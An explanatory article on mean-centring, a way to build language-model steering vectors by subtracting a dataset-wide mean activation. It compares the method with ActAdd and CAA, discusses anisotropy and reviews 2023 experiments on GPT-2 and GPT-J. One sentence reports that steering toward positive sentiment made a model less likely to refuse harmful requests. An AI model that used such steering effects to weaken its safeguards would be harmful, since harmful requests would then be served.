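# Mean-centring: building steering vectors by subtracting a dataset-wide mean

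## Steering vectors and the offset that activations share

Mean-centring is a method for making steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to push its writing towards some property, such as kindness or a fantasy setting. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes little compute and is easy to switch off. Mean-centring differs from other ways of making these vectors in how it handles a large offset that a model's internal states tend to share.

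### Activations and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which a tokenizer might map to the number 1777. A table learned in training then maps 1777 to a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, so the vector for "bank" depends on whether the text is about rivers or loans. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

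The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer reads the running vector, computes an update and adds the update on, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers, it has 1,600 entries. Every later layer reads from the same stream, so a change at one layer carries through to the output. Steering makes such a change on purpose:

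$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A strength of zero has no effect, and a negative one steers the model away from the property. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) still use this equation in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, where they apply it to models that produce pictures as well as text. They first scale $v$ to length one, because otherwise the same $\lambda$ would change the activation more when $v$ is longer. This dependence on length also makes published strengths hard to compare.

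Adding a fixed vector can only work if a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Braun separates a weak form of this linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". For language models, the evidence includes single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and that change the model's behaviour when researchers push activations along them. But experiments with recurrent networks have found "onion-like" codes, in which moving further along an axis leads to a different class of thing instead of more of the same thing. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers and the weak form well supported, which is enough for steering to work some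 of the time. Directions also overlap, and Braun cites a case where steering towards positive sentiment made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Building a vector by subtraction

The equation leaves open where $v$ comes from. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, gave a very simple answer, known as ActAdd. They take two short prompts, one for the wanted property and one for its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens. They run the model on each, record the activations at one layer and subtract:

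$$v = h(\text{“Love”}) - h(\text{“Hate”})$$

They then search for a combination of layer and strength that works, and add the result at the start of the user's prompt. They found that adding the "Love" activations alone, without the subtraction, was less effective.

One pair of prompts is a thin basis for a concept. Whatever else separates the two words, such as their spelling or the phrases they usually turn up in, goes into the vector too. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) spreads the risk over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, define the vector for layer $L$ as

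$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \left[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \right]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the answers that do and do not show the behaviour, and $a_L$ is the activation at the answer. One of their questions proposes to change the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether the model consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The behaviour under study is corrigibility, a willingness to accept such changes, so the positive text is the question followed by "A" and the negative text is the same question followed by "B". Only the last letter differs, and everything that the two texts share drops out of the subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

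Each pair in CAA has one text with the property and one without, so the average of the differences equals the difference between the two sets' average activations. The same method therefore works with two sets of texts that aren't matched in pairs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this "difference-in-means" vector as a widely used estimator. Zeng and colleagues, who average over 100 minimal pairs, treat contrastive examples as the standard method for language models.

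Both methods need something to subtract, and for some targets it is not clear what that should be. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wanted to steer towards behaviour that is hard to define but easy to illustrate. Their main example is the genre of a story. Fantasy stories are easy to collect, but fantasy has no obvious opposite. Subtracting sports stories would give a vector that points away from sport as well as towards fantasy, and CAA-style pairs would require two versions of each story that differ only in genre. Of the alternatives they list, one needs a short description of the behaviour, and another needs a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that must first be trained to break activations into interpretable parts.

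ActAdd can work without a true opposite when a word or two names the target. For example, Turner and colleagues built a vector by subtracting a prompt made only of spaces from the prompt "weddings". But ActAdd cannot take a few hundred example texts as its input.

### Anisotropy

Activations are not centred on zero. They are offset from it in a direction that depends little on what the text is about, a property called anisotropy. A steering vector made by averaging the activations over the fantasy stories, without subtracting anything, would therefore consist largely of this offset, which an average over tax forms would also contain.

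Researchers usually measure it with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosine similarity between the activations of pairs of words drawn at random from unrelated contexts. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In the smallest GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to nearly 1 in the twelfth and last layer.

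The link between this number and an offset is close to exact. Scale every activation to length one and take the mean; the squared length of that mean is the average cosine over all pairs (counting each vector's pairing with itself, which hardly matters in a large sample). A high average cosine therefore implies a mean well away from zero. A simple model in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows how far away. It treats each activation as a shared vector plus random scatter, $h_i = \mu + \sigma \epsilon_i$. In $d$ dimensions the scatter has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and the cosine between two activations comes out near

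$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d}$$

If the offset is as long as the scatter, the cosine is about 0.5. An offset twice as long gives 0.8, and one three times as long gives 0.9.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured the offset themselves before relying on it. For four sizes of GPT-2, they used 44 short texts from a reconstruction of the model's training data and compared all pairs of activations. The residual stream generally had a clear offset, but in GPT-2 Large and XL it started small and grew over the first few layers. In all four models it rose again near the end. The outputs of the attention step, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, had a weaker offset. For larger models, they used the first 100 tokens of 50 web texts. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, two open models from 2021 and 2022, had a substantial offset. Llama-2 7B and 13B had a much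 smaller one, but still above zero.

Figures from 2026 suggest that the offset is not fading as models improve, although Llama-2 alone might give that impression. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured the average cosine between 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences in four small instruction-tuned models. The values in the last column below are rough estimates, converted from these figures using the simple model above.

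| Model | Average cosine | Implied length of offset, relative to scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.686 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.845 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.988 | 9.1 |

In Gemma-3, the sentences' activations point in nearly the same direction. High cosines are also normal in larger surveys. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares 5,000 random pairs at each layer of 21 base models, from 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model. One model, XGLM-4.5B, also has a dip to 0.57 partway through. In four of the five model families, the average rises quickly from the input, stays high for most of the network and falls sharply in the last two layers. This differs from what Ethayarajh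 saw in GPT-2. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions for several Qwen models.

These numbers are not directly comparable. Ethayarajh compared single words, while Jeong compared whole sentences, and averaging over the tokens of a text leaves the shared vector intact but shrinks the scatter. In the simple model, an offset as long as the scatter gives a cosine of 0.5 between single tokens but about 0.95 between averages over 20 tokens. This assumes that the scatter is independent from token to token, which is not true of real text. The layer, the sample of text and any instruction tuning can also change the figure. Some papers use a different statistic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), for example, reports both the cosine and the length of the mean activation divided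 by the mean length of the activations. When all activations have the same length, that ratio is the square root of the average cosine, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.81. The contrast between Llama-2 in 2023 and Llama-3.2 in 2026 may therefore be due as much to method as to the models, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

Researchers have not settled why the offset exists. Some attribute it to the training objective, because a few tokens are very common and most are rare. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy in language models whose objectives should avoid that problem, and in transformers trained on data other than text. They concluded that it probably comes from the architecture. Anisotropy does not seem to be a defect in practice. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the two model families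 that did best on cross-language tasks in the tests by Holmström and colleagues, were also among the most anisotropic.

For steering, it matters more whether subtracting the mean can remove the anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, who argued that much of the apparent anisotropy is a common shift, and that activations spread out far more evenly once the mean is removed. Holmström and colleagues' own data show that a shift does not always explain all of it. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have an average cosine of 0.99, yet at the layers they examined, two directions account for 98% of the variation in Qwen3-8B, while it takes 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Subtracting the mean centres the activations on the origin, but if they vary mostly along a few directions, they will still do so afterwards.

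Mean-centring builds on an older method from *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017; published at ICLR 2018). That paper studied word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. These vectors also share a large mean. Mu and Viswanath subtracted it, then removed the few directions along which the remaining vectors varied most, and the resulting vectors did better on tests such as judging how similar two words are. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) still uses the first step, subtracting the mean before comparing token vectors from six recent models, and credits Mu and Viswanath. Jorgensen and colleagues name *All-but-the-Top* as the direct inspiration for mean-centring, which keeps the subtraction and drops the second step.

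Jorgensen, Cope, Schoots and Shanahan proposed mean-centring in December 2023. The method makes a steering vector by averaging a model's activations over texts that show the desired property, then subtracting the model's average activation over a sample of general training text.

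## The theoretical case for subtracting a dataset-wide mean

Jorgensen and colleagues justify the subtraction with a simple model of what an activation contains. They treat it as a sum of three parts:

$$h_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i$$

The vector $f$ is the direction of the wanted feature, such as fantasy, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength at token $i$. The vector $b$ is the offset that all activations share. The noise term $\varepsilon_i$ contains everything else about the token.

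Now average over every token of the target texts. The offset is the same each time, so it survives in full, while the noise points in different directions and mostly cancels. With $\bar\alpha$ for the average strength, the target mean is

$$m_{\text{target}} \approx \bar\alpha f + b$$

General text covers so many subjects that no single feature stands out, so its average should be close to $b$ alone. Subtracting this baseline mean leaves the feature:

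$$v = m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{general}} \approx \bar\alpha f$$

Averaging over $n$ independent texts divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. With 200 target texts and 200 general ones, the difference between the two means has about a tenth of the noise in a single text.

The offset does no good in a steering vector, because every activation already has it. It can also do harm. Each part of a transformer rescales an activation to a standard size before reading it, so a large extra helping of $b$ shrinks whatever else the activation holds. (GPT-2's rescaling step subtracts a mean too, but that is the average of one vector's own entries, a single number, and subtracting it does not in general remove the offset.)

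Mean-centring removes $b$ only from the steering vector. The model's own activations keep it, and the model may depend on it. In a footnote to *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), an early version of the argument posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2023, Jorgensen guesses that the offset preserves differences in a feature's strength when activations are rescaled. Rescaling gives $0.5f$ and $5f$ the same length, so without an offset they would become the same vector, and later layers couldn't distinguish a slightly loving text from a very loving one. With the offset, $0.5f + b$ and $5f + b$ point in different directions, so they stay distinct after rescaling.

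### The procedure

1. Collect texts that show the wanted property. For the LessWrong post, Jorgensen had ChatGPT write 200 fantasy stories of about eight lines each.
2. Run the model on each text, record the activation at one layer for every token, and average them all. This is the target mean.
3. Do the same for a sample of general text, preferably from the model's training data. This is the baseline mean. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, followed Jorgensen and colleagues here and used 200 web texts of under 500 tokens each, from the data used to train GPT-2.
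4. Subtract the baseline mean from the target mean.
5. Multiply the result by the steering strength λ and add it to the residual stream at the same layer. In the LessWrong post, Jorgensen added it at the first token only, in one case with a strength of 150 before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small.

The baseline mean depends on the model and the layer but not on the target, so one baseline serves any number of steering vectors.

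Researchers use different token positions in steps 2 and 5. To make a vector for a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, Postmus and Abreu average only the activations at the last token of each example prompt. That token is the colon that the answer would follow, where earlier work had found the task information. CAA adds the vector at every position after the prompt, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it at the last token of the prompt. The derivation concerns only the vector's direction, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these positions.

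The layer matters more, because averaging can't recover a feature that the layer doesn't yet represent. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in Llama 2 began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B chat model, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose activations have only four axes: the shared offset, "is a story", "is fantasy" and "is about sport". Fantasy stories average (10, 2, 1, 0), and sports stories average (10, 2, 0, 1). Web text averages (10, 0, 0, 0), and a collection of stories of no particular genre averages (10, 2, 0, 0).

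The ideal fantasy vector would lie along the fantasy axis. How closely the actual vector aligns with that axis depends on what the researcher subtracts from the fantasy mean. The last column shows how long the added vector must be to move an activation one unit along the axis.

| Subtracted mean | Resulting vector | Cosine with the fantasy axis | Length per unit of fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 2, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 10.2 |
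| Web text | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Sports stories | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Genre-free stories | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Without any subtraction, the vector consists almost entirely of the offset. Subtracting the mean of web text, which is mean-centring, is a large improvement, but the result still points more towards "story" than towards "fantasy". Subtracting the mean of sports stories removes the story component but adds a push away from sport. Only subtracting the mean of the genre-free stories leaves just the fantasy component.

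Mean-centring also makes the two genres easier to tell apart. The fantasy mean and the sports mean initially point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. Mean-centring lowers the cosine to 0.8, which is still high because both genres consist of stories.

Whether the leftover story component is a problem depends on the use. It may help someone who wants a model to turn a news report into a fantasy tale. If the prompt is already the start of a story, the component mostly wastes steering strength.

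### Three effects of one subtraction

When Jorgensen wrote the LessWrong post, Turner and colleagues had reported that steering generally worked better when they subtracted a second prompt's activations, but the practice had no principled explanation. Jorgensen argued that subtracting the activations of an opposite prompt has several effects at once, and that researchers would do better to separate them.

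One purpose of the subtraction is to remove the offset that activations share. If the activation for "Love" is *love* + *centre* and the one for "Hate" is *hate* + *centre*, subtracting one from the other cancels *centre*. Subtracting the activation for any other text would also cancel it, as would subtracting the average activation for general text.

Subtracting a mean can also isolate one feature among several. The average over sports stories contains *sports*, *stories* and *centre*. The average over stories on many themes contains *stories* and *centre*, so subtracting it leaves *sports*.

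Subtraction can also bring in a feature that the researcher may not have wanted. "Love" minus "Hate" leaves *love* − *hate*. If the two were exact opposites, this would only double the love part. But they are probably partly separate directions, so the vector pushes the model both toward love and away from hate. In the worked example, subtracting web text only removes the offset, subtracting genre-free stories also isolates the feature, and subtracting sports stories does both but brings in another feature.

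In the post, Jorgensen was fairly confident that removing the offset explains much of the benefit of subtraction, but had not yet run a systematic experiment. Jorgensen also proposed mean-centring as the most principled way to extract a feature, "essentially [...] without proof". This second claim looks too strong because, by the post's own reasoning, a baseline of mixed stories gives a cleaner sports vector than general text does. General text has the practical advantage that the researcher doesn't have to know in advance what else the target texts have in common.

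### How mean-centring relates to CAA

Both methods produce a difference-in-means vector. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* defines this vector using a second set of texts that lacks the feature. General text does not quite meet that condition, since some of it is fantasy.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. It comes from neither the CAA paper nor the mean-centring paper, only from the two definitions. Let a share $p$ of the baseline tokens come from texts like the target texts, with the same mean $m_T$, and let the rest have mean $m_R$. The baseline mean is then $p\,m_T + (1-p)\,m_R$, and the steering vector is

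$$v = m_T - \left[\,p\,m_T + (1-p)\,m_R\,\right] = (1-p)\,(m_T - m_R)$$

Fantasy in the baseline therefore shortens the vector without changing its direction. If 1% of the web text is fantasy, the vector is 1% shorter, and a slightly higher λ makes up for it. But general text is a poor baseline for traits that most text already has. If the target is grammatical English and 95% of the baseline is grammatical, the vector has a twentieth of its full length, while the sampling noise stays about as large as before.

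*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched counterexamples. The shortcut takes the mean over all examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the mean over the full dataset, which includes those examples. By the formula, this gives the same direction as subtracting the mean over only the examples without the behaviour.

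CAA is the case $p = 1/2$. Pool its positive and negative texts in equal numbers, use the pool as the baseline, and the result is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

which is half the CAA vector, in the same direction. Steering with it at λ = 2 is identical to steering with CAA at λ = 1. So the arithmetic of the two methods is the same, and they differ in which baseline the researcher chooses.

That choice has large effects. CAA's matched pairs cancel the topic, style and format of the questions. Subtracting the mean of web text from the mean of the positive texts alone would give a vector that also points towards multiple-choice questions. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction between unpaired data, which gives a difference between class means, and matched alternatives, which reduce "content confounding". The benefit comes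 from what the two sets contain, since shuffling the pairs would leave both means, and therefore the vector, unchanged.

Even matched pairs don't cancel everything. The answer letter differs within each pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter. If "A" were the behaviour-matching answer to most questions, the vector would partly represent the letter "A".

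Matching by hand also takes a lot of work. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) automates it by pairing each positive activation with the negative activation closest to it in cosine distance, then subtracting within the pair. The same negative can be paired with several positives. The paper keeps the differences separate for later processing. Averaging them would give the target mean minus a weighted baseline mean, with the most weight on the negatives that most resemble the targets. In the worked example, a baseline of web text and mixed stories would shift towards the stories.

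Other papers use single words as the baseline. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) splits the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" into a part common to all words and a part specific to that word, and estimates the common part as the mean over 100 varied words. *Steering Awareness* takes the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracts a baseline of 152 neutral words. It calls this CAA, but the method has no matched pairs and is closer to mean-centring, so a method's name doesn't reliably indicate what was subtracted.

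### Where the assumptions can fail

The derivation needs the noise to average to zero. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide a way to check this. They split the activation of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over the whole dataset, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average effect of the position, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average effect of the text and $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is the remainder. If all texts have the same length, averaging over a text's positions removes $\text{pos}_t$ and $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ exactly, and subtracting $\mu$ then leaves $\text{ctx}_c$. A mean-centred vector is therefore the average of $\text{ctx}_c$ over the target texts.

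Those context parts tend to point in similar directions within a document or topic. In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found an average cosine of 0.44 between context parts in the same document or topic cluster, and 0.10 between those in different clusters. The figures for Llama 2 on the same web text were close to these, at 0.43 and 0.17. Anything the target texts share will survive the averaging, however many texts there are. If most of the fantasy stories are about dragons, their mean will reflect dragons as well as fantasy.

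The argument assumes that the target texts have only the wanted feature in common. Jorgensen's fantasy stories were all short and all written by ChatGPT, so the vector may also steer towards ChatGPT's prose style. Subtracting the mean of general web text can't remove that style, but subtracting the mean of ChatGPT stories of the same length and mixed genres could remove both the style and the features common to all stories.

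The remaining assumption is that $b$ is the same wherever the researcher reads it, and this fails at the first token. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that the activation there has a far larger norm than at later positions in both GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B, and they often left it out of their analysis. The large norm comes from a few enormous entries. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured entries of up to about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B, against a median of 0.2. Setting four of these entries to zero destroyed the model's performance, while fixing them at their average values had almost no effect. They behave like an offset, but only at a few tokens.

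If the two datasets differ in text length, large activations at the first token make that difference show up in the mean-centred vector. According to the LessWrong post *the curious case of the bos token*, one entry in GPT-2 Small reaches about 3,000 at the first token, while entries at later positions are typically two orders of magnitude smaller, or around 30. The first token alone therefore adds 30 to the average of that entry in a 100-token text, but only 6 in a 500-token text. Subtracting a baseline of 500-token web texts from a target mean of 100-token stories would leave 24 in that entry, which could easily outweigh the part of the vector that represents fantasy.

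Cutting all texts to the same length or dropping the first token from both averages fixes this. Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues also found the large entries at the first full stop or line break.

Later positions also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on the model. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and Song and Zhong found that the position part was 0.84 times the size of the centred activations. In Llama 2, which encodes position inside the attention step, the ratio was 0.14. In GPT-2 the position part is almost at right angles to the context part, with an average cosine of 0.05. A mismatch in positions would therefore dilute the vector, much as the story axis does in the worked example, without changing the topic it encodes.

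The simple-task vectors of Postmus and Abreu have such a mismatch. Their target mean comes only from the final colon of each prompt, while their baseline mean comes from web text, so the difference also contains whatever is typical of a colon at the end of a list of examples. *Steering Awareness* avoids this problem by reading both the concept prompt and the neutral words at the last prompt token.

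## The 2023 experiments: word readouts, toxicity, story genre and simple tasks

Jorgensen tried mean-centring informally in the August 2023 LessWrong post, and the December paper added larger tests. Together they cover the words a vector promotes, toxic comments, story genres, and simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. The models tested were mainly GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B.

### Word readouts

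A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 stores one vector $w_t$ for each of its 50,257 tokens, and the score of token $t$ is the dot product of $w_t$ with the activation. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same step to activations from the middle of the network and found that the top-scoring words often made sense. nostalgebraist called this the logit lens, because a raw score is called a "logit". It probably works because all layers add to the same residual stream, which tends to keep their activations in one coordinate system.

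A steering vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so the lens works on it too. In the notation of the derivation, a target mean without any subtraction gives token $t$ the score

$$w_t \cdot m_{\text{target}} \approx \bar\alpha \, (w_t \cdot f) + w_t \cdot b$$

The second term is the same whatever the target texts are about. If the offset $b$ is long enough, that term determines the ranking, and every genre gets the same list of words.

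At layer 29 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, Jorgensen found that the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top seven tokens in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful", "vast" and "larger". The eighth token was "formidable" for fantasy, "colossal" for science fiction and "obvious" for sports. Most other intermediate layers showed the same pattern. The first few did not, which fits the finding that the offset in GPT-2 XL starts small and grows.

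Subtracting the baseline mean changed the lists almost completely. In the last row of the table, the baseline is the mean of stories in mixed genres instead of the mean of general text.

| Vector | Top eight tokens |
|---|---|
| Fantasy, centred | Elven, warrior, jewel, enchantment, realms, magical, Celestial, Primordial |
| Science fiction, centred | cosmic, interstellar, asteroid, disemb, dimensional, Celestial, wasteland, explorer |
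| Sports, centred | swirling, clenched, sto, pounding, flames, longing, clasp, grit |
| Sports minus mixed stories | applause, clinch, cheering, spectators, scoreboard, clin, Wembley, announcer |

The centred sports list is the weak one, because "clenched", "pounding" and "grit" suggest a dramatic story about an athlete more than sport itself. Subtracting the mean of mixed stories instead gives words that are much more clearly about sport, as expected from the argument for a closer baseline.

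Jorgensen's uncentred lists may also help explain an odd result in the original logit lens post. For the input "GPT-3, an", the lens decoded GPT-2's middle layers as "enormous" and "massive". These words may reflect the shared offset rather than a prediction about the sentence, since both are near the top of the uncentred lists and "massive" can't follow "an". nostalgebraist had interpreted them as sensible early predictions of the next word.

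The word lists are good evidence that the offset dominates an uncentred average in this model, because three unrelated sets of stories would otherwise be unlikely to produce the same seven words. They are weaker evidence that the centred vectors are good for steering. Jorgensen calls them anecdotal, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what an activation contains. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduces a trained refinement of the lens, describes the original as useful but "often brittle".

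The post therefore also gives three samples of steered text. Without steering, GPT-2 Small continued a line about a girl and a goose egg with text about the Dallas Cowboys. With a centred Shakespeare vector, it wrote mock-archaic prose about a fading maiden. In the second sample, a fantasy vector with the sports mean subtracted was added at a strength of 60, and a boy who had been kicking a football instead went to a lake with a magical creature. In GPT-2 XL, a science-fiction vector at a strength of 180 changed a story about a toy company into one about a war against aliens. The post describes this last sample as subtracting the mean of mixed stories, but the formula next to it subtracts the sports mean. The samples show that such vectors can work, but each is a single completion, so they don't show how often. Jorgensen used GPT-2 Small for two of them because good settings were easier to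 find there.

### Toxicity

In the toxicity test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 comments and had it write the rest. They compared five conditions and scored the results with automatic classifiers.

| Condition | Source of the vector | What is subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, loving | 500 loving texts | Mean of general text |
| Centred, non-toxic | Non-toxic comments | Mean of general text |
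| Uncentred, loving | Loving texts | Nothing |
| ActAdd | One word | The opposite word |
| Unsteered | None | – |

The experiments used strengths of 65 and 80 for vectors made from averages, and 5 for ActAdd. The ActAdd strength is within the range of 3 to 15 that Turner and colleagues describe as typical for their method. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so it probably leaves a much shorter vector than the difference between two single prompts, and a shorter vector needs a larger multiplier. The higher strengths therefore don't mean that mean-centring pushed the model more than ten times as hard.

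Jorgensen and colleagues cite this test as part of their evidence that mean-centring improves steering. Comparing the loving vectors with and without the subtraction tests that claim most directly, since little else should differ. The comparison with ActAdd is harder to interpret because ActAdd used one pair of words, while mean-centring used 500 texts. Any advantage over ActAdd could come from the extra data as easily as from the centring. CAA, which averages over many pairs, would have been a fairer comparison, but Panickssery and colleagues only published it that same month.

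Ninety-five comments is also a small sample. If each continuation is scored as either toxic or not, and about half are toxic, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Two conditions would then have to differ by roughly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reusing the same comments in every condition should narrow that margin somewhat, but methods with similar rates would still be hard to rank.

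A bigger gap is that Jorgensen and colleagues did not measure fluency, although the sample outputs are often broken. A toxicity classifier can give garbled text a good score because it contains nothing offensive. A vector that damages the model's writing may therefore appear to make it less toxic, and this risk grows with the steering strength.

Turner and colleagues had already checked whether steering with a wedding vector damaged a model's other abilities. On 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with a missing word, steering hardly changed how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. On ordinary web documents, it made wedding-related text easier for the model to predict without making unrelated text much harder. Even so, they wrote that they did not understand when large strengths damage a model's abilities. Similar checks on the loving vectors would have shown whether the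 model was still writing normally at a strength of 65 or 80.

### Story genre

The genre test is closest to the problem that motivated mean-centring. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each genre. They made a centred vector from each set, added it at layer 3 with a strength of 60, and had the model continue the opening of a story. They scored each continuation by looking for word stems typical of the target genre. A stem such as "magic" would also match "magical" and "magician".

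They judged the vectors effective on this measure, but their figure has no uncentred condition, so it can show that a mean-centred vector steers a story but not that the centring is responsible. An uncentred vector might have done nearly as well, or it might have failed completely, as the word lists from GPT-2 XL suggest.

The scoring is also somewhat circular, because the prompts and the word lists come from the same sets of stories as the vectors. If, hypothetically, GPT-3.5 put an "ancient prophecy" in every other fantasy story, those words would shape the vector and also raise the score when the steered model produced them. A vector for GPT-3.5's usual fantasy vocabulary would then score as well as a vector for the genre itself. Story openings and word lists from human authors would have distinguished the two.

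Turner and colleagues had scored their wedding vector similarly, by counting nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" in 200 completions at each layer. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered completions contained at least one of these words, compared with about 2% without steering. They didn't draw the list from example texts, but it included "weddings", the prompt they had used to make the vector. Word counts like these are a reasonable way to detect a change of topic, but they can't distinguish a coherent fantasy story from a string of fantasy words. The genre test, like the toxicity test, therefore doesn't measure fluency.

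### Simple tasks

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from a different use of steering, where each answer is either right or wrong. A language model can often infer a task from examples. If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals and ends with "Japan", the model will answer "Tokyo" without being told the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model's activations hold a representation of the task that a researcher could move to a prompt without examples.

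Their simplest attempt was an average. They collected prompts with examples of a task $t$, took the activation at the last token of each prompt at one layer $\ell$, and averaged:

$$\bar h_\ell^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of prompts. They then added this average to the activation at the last token of a prompt that contained only a new query. Adding the average for antonyms at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model give the opposite of a new word 24.3% of the time.

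This is a target mean with nothing subtracted, so it should contain the whole shared offset. Todd and colleagues did not try centring it. They went on to a more elaborate method, which looks for the parts of the model that carry the task:

1. Record the output of every attention head on prompts with correct examples, and average it for each task. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention step, and GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of 28 layers.
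2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer reveals the task, and run the model again.
3. During that run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the rise over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept ten.
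5. Add up the average outputs of those heads on the task in question. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The reported results cover six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb in the past tense and making a noun plural. The figures below are averages over the six tasks, with the vector added at layer 9 of GPT-J. They include only queries that the model gets right when given ten correct examples.

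| Added to the activation | No examples in the prompt | Examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Average activation | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

The average activation evidently encodes the task, since it doubles accuracy when the prompt has misleading examples, but it has very little effect in a bare prompt at this layer. The function vector does well in both cases. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) still uses the same procedure, over 37 tasks, to find function-vector heads.

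Jorgensen and colleagues also tested whether centring improves the simple average. Using the same six tasks and the same model, they subtracted the baseline mean from the average activation. At layer 15, average accuracy rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Unlike in the genre test, the two conditions differ only in the subtraction. Broken text also can't raise the score, because only correct answers count.

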